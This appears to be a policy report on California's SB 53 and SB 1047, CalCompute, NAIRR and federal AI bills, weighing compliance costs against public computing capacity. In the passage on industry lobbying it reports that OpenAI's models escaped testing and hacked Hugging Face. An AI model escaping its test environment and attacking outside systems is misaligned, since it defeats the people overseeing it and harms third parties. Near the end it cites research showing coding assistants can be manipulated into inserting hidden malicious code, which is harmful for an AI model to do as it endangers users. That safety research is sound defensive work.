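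Obernolte argued for the bill out of concern about concentrated computing power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quoted him telling the committee that, as computing needs grow, "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". He wanted to keep such research going in universities, but did not argue that NAIRR would help startups compete with those companies. The bill treats safety as a subject for researchers to study, and neither the House nor the Senate version imposes duties on developers. The Senate sponsors promised that the bill would improve the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness" of AI, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Sen. Todd Young's office.

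### Federal bills that joined NAIRR to safety rules

Obernolte also led the closest federal equivalent of Wiener's package. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, available from Trahan's office as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), begins with the governance of frontier models and covers NAIRR in section 423.

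Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the proposal's main terms. Large frontier developers would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and hire an independent organization to audit whether they followed it. SB 53 does not require such an audit. CAISI would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year for three years. For three years, states could not regulate AI development. NAIRR would become a permanent program that could accept cash, services and property from private donors. Its computers could be part of a testbed where government and industry would look for security flaws and dangerous abilities in AI systems.

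That testbed links public computing to safety more closely than anything in the California bills, because the draft named NAIRR as a participant in assessing AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It is less clear who could have used it, since national laboratories and federal agencies would have run the testbeds, and a university group using NAIRR might not have had access.

The draft drew objections that including NAIRR did not address. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, attacked its preemption of state laws. The most enthusiastic comment on NAIRR came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, which listed NAIRR first among the things it liked. The Chamber of Progress had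 likewise praised CalCompute while opposing the bill that contained it.

Three weeks after the draft appeared, a science committee approved NAIRR as a standalone measure with no votes against it. The comparison with the draft is imperfect, because such a committee faces few of the disputes that preemption causes when it approves a research program. But SB 53 has a similar history, since the Senate had unanimously passed its CalCompute provisions before the safety rules were added.

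On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of the larger draft as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, and would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with one national standard. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention NAIRR. On the worry about small firms, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said that the bill covered "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, much the same answer Wiener had given in California.

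Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broader Republican proposal, would write both CAISI and NAIRR into statute and replace the patchwork of state laws with what she calls "one federal rulebook", MeriTalk reported. *Federal Trump America AI Act Aspires to Unify U.S. Tech Strategy* describes the bill's NAIRR as giving students and small businesses the computing power "typically reserved for tech giants", a wider promise than the pilot's. The bill would also impose strict copyright rules and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Both provisions divide Republicans, so the bill is unlikely to pass.

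The FRONTIER Act matters more for SB 53 because, if Congress passed it by itself, the national standard would probably displace California's safety duties on large developers. NAIRR would still have $30 million a year, and CalCompute would still have no appropriation.

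## Which firms the safety rules burden, and whether public computing reaches them

Public computing offsets the cost of a safety rule only for a firm that both pays that cost and receives computing time. Few firms are likely to do both under SB 53, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while public computing programs mainly serve academics and small businesses. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup that had raised enough money for one very large training run could have faced the full cost of compliance.

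### Who owes what under SB 53

SB 53 sorts developers by the computing power they use for training and by their revenue in the previous calendar year. The enacted text from the California Legislature divides the duties as follows:

| Provision | Large frontier developers | Smaller frontier developers | Everyone below 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | No |
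| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let safety staff disclose serious dangers, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish, follow and review a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
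| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Yes | No | No |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No | No |

The basic transparency report takes little work. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer can put all of this in the model card it would probably publish anyway. The safety framework takes much more work because it must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

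SB 53's penalty section names only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek the civil penalty against it. Safety staff could still sue the developer for retaliation and recover their legal fees. The attorney general might also try to sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, though a court could take the omission of smaller developers from the penalty section as a sign that legislators meant to spare them.

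Developers that train models with less than 10^26 operations have no duties under these rules. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure, but the transparency report is due only when it makes the model available to others.

### Who would have owed what under SB 1047

SB 1047's main threshold would have applied every duty in the bill to developers that trained a new model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and none to developers below either figure. A company with no revenue that exceeded both figures would have needed the same shutdown capability, safety protocol and yearly audit as Google. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

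SB 1047's $100 million cost test may have mattered more than its threshold for the number of operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to a 2025 draft of SB 53, cites an estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, SB 1047 would have covered only runs above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that figure would have risen as computing got cheaper. Only the Legislature could have changed the cost test, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. Encina Advisors gave this test too little weight when it warned that growth in computing power would bring many startups under the bill.

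The bill had separate rules for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Below those thresholds, the original developer kept responsibility for derivatives of its model. Under the bill's literal wording, though, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, which may have been a drafting error.

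Even so, the original developer had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including cheap ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted in June 2024 that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's statement that behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 1.3 trillion weights, that takes:

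6 × (1.3 × 10^12) × 200,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 operations

One chip running at its rated speed can do that much arithmetic in under half an hour. Responsibility passed to the new developer only at a threshold about 19 million times higher. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead of a guarantee, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The Chamber of Progress complained on behalf of startups that train their own models, as it also did in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It is right that whoever trained the original model bore most of the cost, but a startup had to spend $100 million on one model before it bore that cost.

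### When compliance costs keep a firm out

A simple condition shows when a rule changes a firm's decision. Let R be the revenue a firm expects from a model after paying its staff and other ordinary costs, K the cost of computing power and C the cost of compliance. The firm enters the market if:

R > K + C

The rule therefore keeps out only firms that would have made a profit of C or less without it. If a public program gives the firm computing time worth S, the condition becomes:

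R > K + C − S

A firm is at least as well off as before the rule if the value of its free computing time, S, is at least as large as its compliance cost, C. A firm with no compliance cost still gains from free computing time, but it has no cost to offset. A firm that pays for compliance and gets no computing time gains nothing from the program, however generous it is to others.

### Estimates of the compliance cost

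The nearest official estimate comes from the federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's order. The department estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and it expected zero to 15 companies to qualify (Federal Register, 2024). Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies to get 333 each. With five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

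Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed that compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Pundi X doesn't train frontier models, but this is one of the few estimates in dollars.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to the California laws. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to estimate the work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. They are not measurements, and they were based on a draft that was stricter than SB 53, with outside audits and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour for outside lawyers and engineers, the highest first-year estimate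 would come to $843,000.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. The percentage is a poor guide for frontier models because the work of writing a safety report doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips.

These sums are small compared with the cost of training. Even $843,000 is under 1 percent of the $110 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that frontier training programs cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, so these sums are a shrinking share of training costs.

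Because the estimates treat C as fixed, they leave out the largest costs a rule can impose. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have cost a developer all the revenue it expected from them, and the bill's penalties rose with training cost. SB 53 has no such ban, and its penalties apply only to large companies.

Experience with European privacy law suggests why the tiers matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, one of which found that it raised firms' overall production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. But the burden fell mainly on small firms, and large ones benefited from the resulting concentration. The review concludes that lawmakers should reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies. SB 53 does this, so the largest firms pay more than their challengers, at least in dollars,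 and the law is a weak example of the simplest form of the entrenchment argument.

### A university lab, a startup and a challenger

A university lab might need 100,000 GPU-hours for a study of small models. At $2 an hour, a public program that supplied them would save the lab $200,000. The lab may be unable to do the work otherwise, so this is a real benefit. But the study would use far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the lab has no compliance cost for the benefit to offset.

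If a private university with billions of dollars in revenue did cross the threshold, it would probably count as a large frontier developer under SB 53, even if its lab had little money, because the revenue test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates. New York exempts universities engaged in academic research, but SB 53 has no such exemption.

On the most natural reading of SB 53, a startup that spends $1 million adapting an open model has no duties under the law, even if the original developer used more than 10^26 operations. The law counts the original run when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which on this reading includes only the computing power the startup uses itself.

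SB 1047 would not have covered this startup either. Reaching the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $33 million at the same $2 rent. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes a stricter threshold of 15 percent of the computing power used for the original training, but argues that only large organizations could afford to reach even this. At frontier scale, 15 percent would cost more than $15 million. Free computing time would help the startup compete, but again there would be no direct cost from the law for it to offset.

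Public computing could offset the burden of the safety rules only for a challenger about to cross the threshold. Suppose a company with $60 million in revenue plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which needs about 66 million GPU-hours and costs $132 million. Under SB 53 it would be a smaller frontier developer with light duties. Even if those duties took the 333 hours in the federal estimate, they would cost about $100,000 at $300 an hour, the price of 50,000 GPU-hours.

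Under SB 1047, the same company would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements. If an audit brought its yearly compliance cost to $2 million, a grant of one million GPU-hours would cover it. That grant equals about 114 chips running for a year, or 1.5 percent of the GPU-hours the training run needs. A modest public program could in principle have offset the compliance cost of SB 1047 for one or two challengers.

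Public computing programs might not have chosen the firms that the safety rules burden. A venture-backed startup without a federal grant doesn't qualify for NAIRR, and CalCompute has no machines to offer. Computing time would also help with legal bills only indirectly, whereas a cash grant would pay them directly and an exemption would cost the state nothing. A $2 million difference would change the decision to go ahead only for a company that expected to almost exactly break even on a $132 million project, and nobody can forecast revenue from a new model that precisely.

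When the challenger passes $500 million in revenue and takes on SB 53's full duties, a cost of $843,000 is about 0.17 percent of its revenue. It no longer needs help with compliance, and public programs are not meant for companies like it.

Subsidizing a challenger may also affect safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a mathematical model of developers competing to build a dangerous technology. In the model, subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically makes everyone safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes everyone less safe. The people running a real program would struggle to tell these two kinds of developer apart. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to choose grantees solely to increase competition.

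### Crossing the threshold on public machines

A large enough grant of computing time could create a compliance burden. SB 1047 valued computing power at average market prices, regardless of what the developer paid. A startup that used 55 million free GPU-hours would have used computing power valued at $110 million, which exceeded the bill's cost threshold. If a violation then caused harm, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $11 million, even if the startup had never had that much money.

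Under SB 53, a grantee with little revenue would take on only the light duties. But if a startup and a private university trained the model together, both might count as having trained it, and the university's revenue could make it a large developer with the full set of duties. The startup would not become a large developer too, because the law treats organizations as affiliates only if one controls the other or both are under common control. The consortium designing CalCompute could avoid disputes by requiring applicants to state in advance who would be the developer.

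SB 1047 would have required anyone who operated a large computing cluster to record the identity, business purpose and source of payment of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. Most violations would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000 the first time and $100,000 after that.

A state agency running CalCompute would probably not have had these duties, because the California bill seemed to bind only nongovernmental bodies. The University of California's status is less clear, because the state constitution entrusts it to a corporation, the Regents. But that corporation is part of the state, and a court would probably have found that the bill didn't bind the university either. A private contractor operating the cluster could not have used this defense.

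CalCompute might also have been too small for the duties to apply, because they covered only clusters with the power of about 100,000 leading chips of 2024. SB 53 has no such duties, but an application for free computing time would ask for the user's identity and purpose anyway.

### Burdens on firms the law exempts

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the real burden is indirect. A firm with C equal to zero may still lose access to an open model it builds on, face a lower threshold later, find investors more cautious, or be subject to rules its biggest competitors helped write.

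SB 1047 raised a serious worry that developers would stop releasing open models, because it held the original developer responsible for some of what others did with its weights. SB 53 mostly removes that worry. *SB 53 FAQs* noted that the bill penalized failures of transparency, not harm done by a model, and that developers of open models would not have to report incidents they could not have known about. The enacted law keeps both features. A company could still hesitate to release weights if its own framework promised safeguards that users can remove, because violating the framework carries a penalty.

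Ordinary grants of computing time could not make up for the lack of an open model. A startup with $1 million of free computing time gets 500,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of what a training run of 10^26 operations requires. A public program could help by training one large model for everyone to share, an approach closer to the open-model project that NSF supports than to dividing a cluster among applicants.

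Legislators could also extend the rules to more firms. The 2025 draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer, but not to include less well-resourced developers. The enacted law lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but leaves the decision to the Legislature, so an agency can't extend the rules to small firms on its own.

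There will still be pressure to cover more firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's expert group, warned that criteria based on a developer's size could miss small but influential companies, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. SB 53's findings acknowledge that further legislation may be needed for smaller companies. The duties on covered firms may also grow. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, and kill switches.

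If those duties applied to small developers, public computing would become more relevant, because part of the cost of complying would be the computing used in safety tests. A public cluster could supply that computing directly, but not the engineers who design the tests or the lawyers who write up the results.

Investors respond to what the rules might become as well as to what they are. If an investor sees a 10 percent chance that a startup will one day face $2 million in compliance costs, the expected loss is $200,000, and a cautious investor will value the startup at more than $200,000 less. Free computing time reduces the cash a startup needs, and so the number of investors it must persuade, but it does not ease the fear of an open-ended lawsuit. Encina Advisors relied on this kind of uncertainty in its study of SB 1047, but did not estimate the cost to any firm. One of its examples was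 whether researchers' salaries counted toward the $100 million threshold, but the final text counted only computing power.

Of the burdens, computing power can do least about the influence of large companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. This lobbying probably did small firms little harm, since the amendments lightened the duties and raised the revenue threshold. Large companies can also push for stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

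The hack gave OpenAI an obvious safety reason to ask for the rules, but the company may also have wanted rules that its challengers would find harder to meet. The request alone doesn't show which mattered more. Public computing might help a little over time by letting more people train and test models themselves. The Department of Technology must consult academics and the open-source community about definitions, and people with that experience can give it advice that doesn't come from a large developer, though they still won't have OpenAI's lobbyists.

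### Evidence from 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no direct evidence of how SB 53 had affected smaller developers. The first official reports, on safety incidents, whistleblower complaints and definitions, are due in 2027, and none is required to measure compliance costs. There may also be very few firms to study. In 2025, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations, and neither was a struggling startup. More developers have probably passed it since, but not necessarily many with less than $500 million in revenue.

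A challenger may now have to comply with frontier AI laws in more than one state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois along with California and New York among the states with such laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Much of the work of complying in one state should therefore carry over to the others, but the details differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York allows less time than California for reporting an incident and also requires developers to file corporate information with the state. New York won't enforce its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, so the law's effect on small firms is also unknown.

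California's new verification law, SB 813, could favor large firms even though it requires nothing of small ones. Moses explains that audits under the law are voluntary, but that having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone sues over harm from a model. Companies that can afford an audit therefore get some legal protection that poorer competitors lack. The surcharge that the Government Operations Agency has proposed to fund CalCompute would make those audits more expensive. A smaller firm that bought one would help pay for CalCompute whether or not it could get computing time there.

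## How much computing the public programs supply

A single training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of NAIRR's university machines for about four years, while the largest private data center of May 2026 could have finished it in about four days. NAIRR therefore doesn't have enough computing for a challenger to train a frontier model. But much useful research needs far less computing, and some of it can run on a handful of chips.

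### One training run at 2026 prices

Nvidia rates its H100, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose they reach 40 percent of the rated speed. One chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the run takes:

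10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

That is about eight years on 1,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 or 29 days on 100,000.

The price depends on how the developer rents computing power, and rental prices rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. IntuitionLabs checked sellers' price lists on 10 October 2026 and found H100s at $3.99 an hour from Lambda and Runpod, two specialist cloud companies. Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for time reserved and paid for in advance.

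The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) implies that each chip in Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, performs 5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. That rating almost certainly assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that ordinary training doesn't use, so half the figure, 2.5 × 10^15, is more realistic. At 40 percent of that speed, the run takes 28 million GPU-hours, or 116 days on 10,000 chips.

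Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median list price of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips in November 2026. The group includes some cheaper models, so a top Blackwell chip may cost a little more.

| Chip and type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 69 million | $118 million |
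| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 69 million | $163 million |
| H100, Lambda or Runpod list price, October 2026 | $3.99 | 69 million | $277 million |
| H100, Amazon reserved block, October 2026 | $5.97 | 69 million | $415 million |
| Blackwell, median list price for newest chips, November 2026 | $5.45 | 28 million | $151 million |

A buyer of this size would negotiate, so the contract prices are the better guide for the H100. Developers could also cut the cost by up to half by doing some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast. But the table covers only the cost of the final run, and developers spend heavily on earlier experiments and failed attempts.

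A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would have exceeded SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold at these prices, but not at those of mid-2024. The bill's drafters could reasonably have expected computing to keep getting cheaper, but the price of renting an H100 rose.

### What NAIRR's machines add up to

Public programs own many kinds of chip, so comparing their computing power requires a common unit. The research group Epoch AI measures each site in H100-equivalents, which are the combined peak speed of all its chips divided by the peak speed of one H100. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100, and a Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s.

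In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the NAIRR pilot's six systems could perform a combined 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, which it equated with roughly 5,000 H100s. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the figure is closer to 3,800. Both figures make the pilot look stronger than it was, because 87.5 percent of the capacity came from Summit, an aging supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to retire that October. The other systems together equaled about 470 H100s.

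CSET also calculated that the pilot had allocated only 3.2 × 10^24 operations to all projects combined, even assuming that every chip ran at full rated speed. That is about 3 percent of one run of 10^26 operations.

NSF has since replaced some of the lost capacity. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a talk for applicants, listed the chips at each site in September 2025. These add up to 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and 872 A100s, plus some older models. *Investing in the Future of Research*, from ACCESS, the NSF program that allocates time on university supercomputers, describes another 272 chips of the H100 generation that NSF bought for NAIRR projects at the University of Illinois. The total is about 2,000 H100-equivalents, excluding experimental AI hardware and commercial cloud services, which are not always available.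 The offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused at the time of the talk.

NAIRR users get only part of those 2,000, because the universities also serve other scientists. According to ACCESS, NAIRR projects get 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year on the two Illinois machines, Delta and DeltaAI. That is about 800,000 H100-hours, equivalent to some 94 H100 chips running around the clock, and perhaps a tenth of the two machines' capacity. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had pledged more than that in a single gift of one million H100-hours, which is about one seventieth of the computing needed for a frontier training run.

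Horizon, a much larger NSF machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), opened to early users on 17 November 2026. It has 4,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and belongs to a facility in which NSF is investing more than $400 million, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). If Horizon did nothing else, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. But the researchers who helped design it want to simulate galaxies, earthquakes, viruses and the forces between quarks, so NAIRR projects can expect only a share of its time.

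Horizon also accounts for most of the top-end computing power at American universities. UT Austin (2025) announced that it had more AI computing power than any other university, and more than 4,000 of its chips are in Horizon. The federal government therefore paid for most of the leading academic cluster in the United States.

### Public machines beside private ones

Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller than Horizon but specifically serves AI projects. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. Dawn, in Cambridge, began with 1,024 slightly slower Intel chips. Together the two machines provide about 6,300 H100-equivalents. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the British government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, to 420 "AI exaflops". That rating is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, so it corresponds to about 106,000 H100-equivalents.

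The European Union has gone further with its AI Factories, which combine a public supercomputer with training and technical help. Unlike NAIRR, they admit startups and other small firms without requiring a government research grant. Their largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the H100 generation. Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain together add about 13,000 H100-equivalents. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

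The largest private sites already exceed those plans. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data center reached about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and projected that Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, would pass a million that July. For sites of this kind, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size would make little difference to the comparison:

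| Machines | H100-equivalents | Time for one run of 10^26 at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York (Alpha and the planned Beta) | 850 | 9 years |
| NAIRR's university machines | 2,000 | 4 years |
| Britain's AI Research Resource (Isambard-AI and Dawn) | 6,300 | 15 months |
| Horizon, Texas | 10,000 | 290 days |
| Four large EU machines | 37,000 | 11 weeks |
| Meta Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 4 days |
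| Colossus 2, projected for July 2026 | 1,100,000 | Under 3 days |

The training times for the public programs are too short because they assume that every chip in a program works on one model. The chips are in different cities, and a training run requires them to exchange data constantly. It is fairer to consider the largest single machine, JUPITER, which would need about four months. A public supercomputer can therefore already train a model above SB 53's threshold, provided that its managers turn away all other users until the run finishes. Companies don't usually devote a whole data center to one run either, but they have spare capacity.

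Electricity gives a rough check on these numbers that doesn't depend on chip ratings. Horizon has a new 20-megawatt data center. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

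Governments own some bigger machines, mostly for national laboratories. In May 2025 the largest public one in the world was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's first Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. The Department of Energy is installing two clusters of 10,000 GPUs each at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Dario Gil, the department's under secretary for science, described them in a speech at a March 2026 meeting of academic computing centers, where he also said that universities lacked enough AI supercomputing capacity (CASC, 2026).

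The public share of AI supercomputer capacity has been shrinking for years. In Epoch AI's data, private owners held 40 percent of capacity in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates held for one more year, the public share would fall from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

Even 20 percent overstates what public programs offer to AI researchers and startups. That figure includes machines for weapons research and climate modeling, and governments usually announce their supercomputers while companies often don't disclose theirs. Chip sales are a better guide to scale. The public programs in the table have about 56,000 H100-equivalents in total, or about 0.3 percent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Private sellers have no reason to change their prices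 in response to a public option that small. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### What university researchers can use

Researchers documented the gap between universities and companies before NAIRR existed. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of 2024's "notable" models, a broader category.

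*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in the areas that use the most computing power, especially large general-purpose models. Academics had turned instead to studying and adapting open models that companies had trained. A shortage of computing power is an obvious explanation, and the timing fits, but companies also hired many leading academics and hold data that universities lack. The timing also can't show how many of those academics would have trained large models if they'd had the chips.

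Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. Eight H100s running all year provide about 70,000 GPU-hours, a thousandth of what a frontier training run uses. The sample was small, and researchers short of GPUs may have been more likely to volunteer.

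The same paper also gives a reason for optimism. It shows how to reproduce Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, on four GPUs in 18 days. The original training took 64 GPUs three days, so this cuts the total from 192 GPU-days to 72. Careful engineering would have made up for much of the hardware academics lacked, but they had been assuming they couldn't train such models at all.

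*The Main Resource is the Human*, an earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers published by Musser and colleagues in 2023, found that most weren't held back mainly by computing power. They were more concerned about finding skilled people. The answers predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about 2026, but they still caution against assuming that every laboratory without a cluster wants one.

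No survey of similar scope covers 2026, and some changes since 2024 have increased researchers' access to computing while others have reduced it. Horizon has added more capacity than all of NAIRR's university machines had before it. But the list price of an H100 at Lambda rose from $2.99 an hour in 2025 to $3.99, so a laboratory with a fixed budget for rented chips can buy a quarter less time. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, which introduces a 2026 study for NSF, describes both the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the cost of the hardware as "outpacing public investment".

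### What smaller clusters can do

A typical NAIRR request is tiny by the standards of the large companies. Michael and Middelkoop cited one application as an excellent example. It asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another kind of chip, for 200 training runs on various model designs. One frontier run uses about as much computing as 1,400 such requests.

Still, 50,000 GPU-hours go a long way. On H100s at 40 percent of rated speed they provide 7.2 × 10^22 operations. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for each weight, which would allow:

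6 × (24.5 billion weights) × (490 billion tokens) ≈ 7.2 × 10^22 operations

A university team could therefore train a respectable language model from scratch once, if no run had to be repeated. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train. On H100s, that would take around 215,000 GPU-hours and cost about $860,000 at $3.99 per GPU-hour.

Adapting an existing model is much cheaper. Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 290 GPU-hours, which costs less than $1,200 at the same price. A biologist could adapt the model to the literature in their specialty, and a safety researcher could test whether a little extra training removes its safeguards.

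Several NAIRR projects study the safety of models. According to NSF, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test AI coding assistants. The team found that an attacker could manipulate an assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal. At Cornell, researchers used a NAIRR starter allocation for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which models try to tie and untie knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex, a limitation that would matter if such models were used to control robots.

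Interpretability research benefits most from shared computing, because a laboratory with eight chips can't load the largest open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University that uses DeltaAI, keeps large open models running on shared machines and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter the models' internal calculations over the internet. Many teams can study one copy of a model, and each needs only a few minutes of chip time, so a public cluster of a few hundred chips can serve a large part of the interpretability field.

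Researchers who test closed models need credits instead of chips. Michael and Middelkoop's examples include a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credit, enough to run a public information service for a year. Evaluators can also benefit from a formal position in government. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has priority access to the country's AI Research Resource, and developers let it test some models before release. Neither California nor NAIRR guarantees outside researchers both chips and model access.

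Teaching requires the least computing. One sample request would give 150 students 20 hours each on half an A100 for a final project. The total is 3,000 hours, equivalent to about 500 H100-hours, which Prometheus could deliver in under three seconds.

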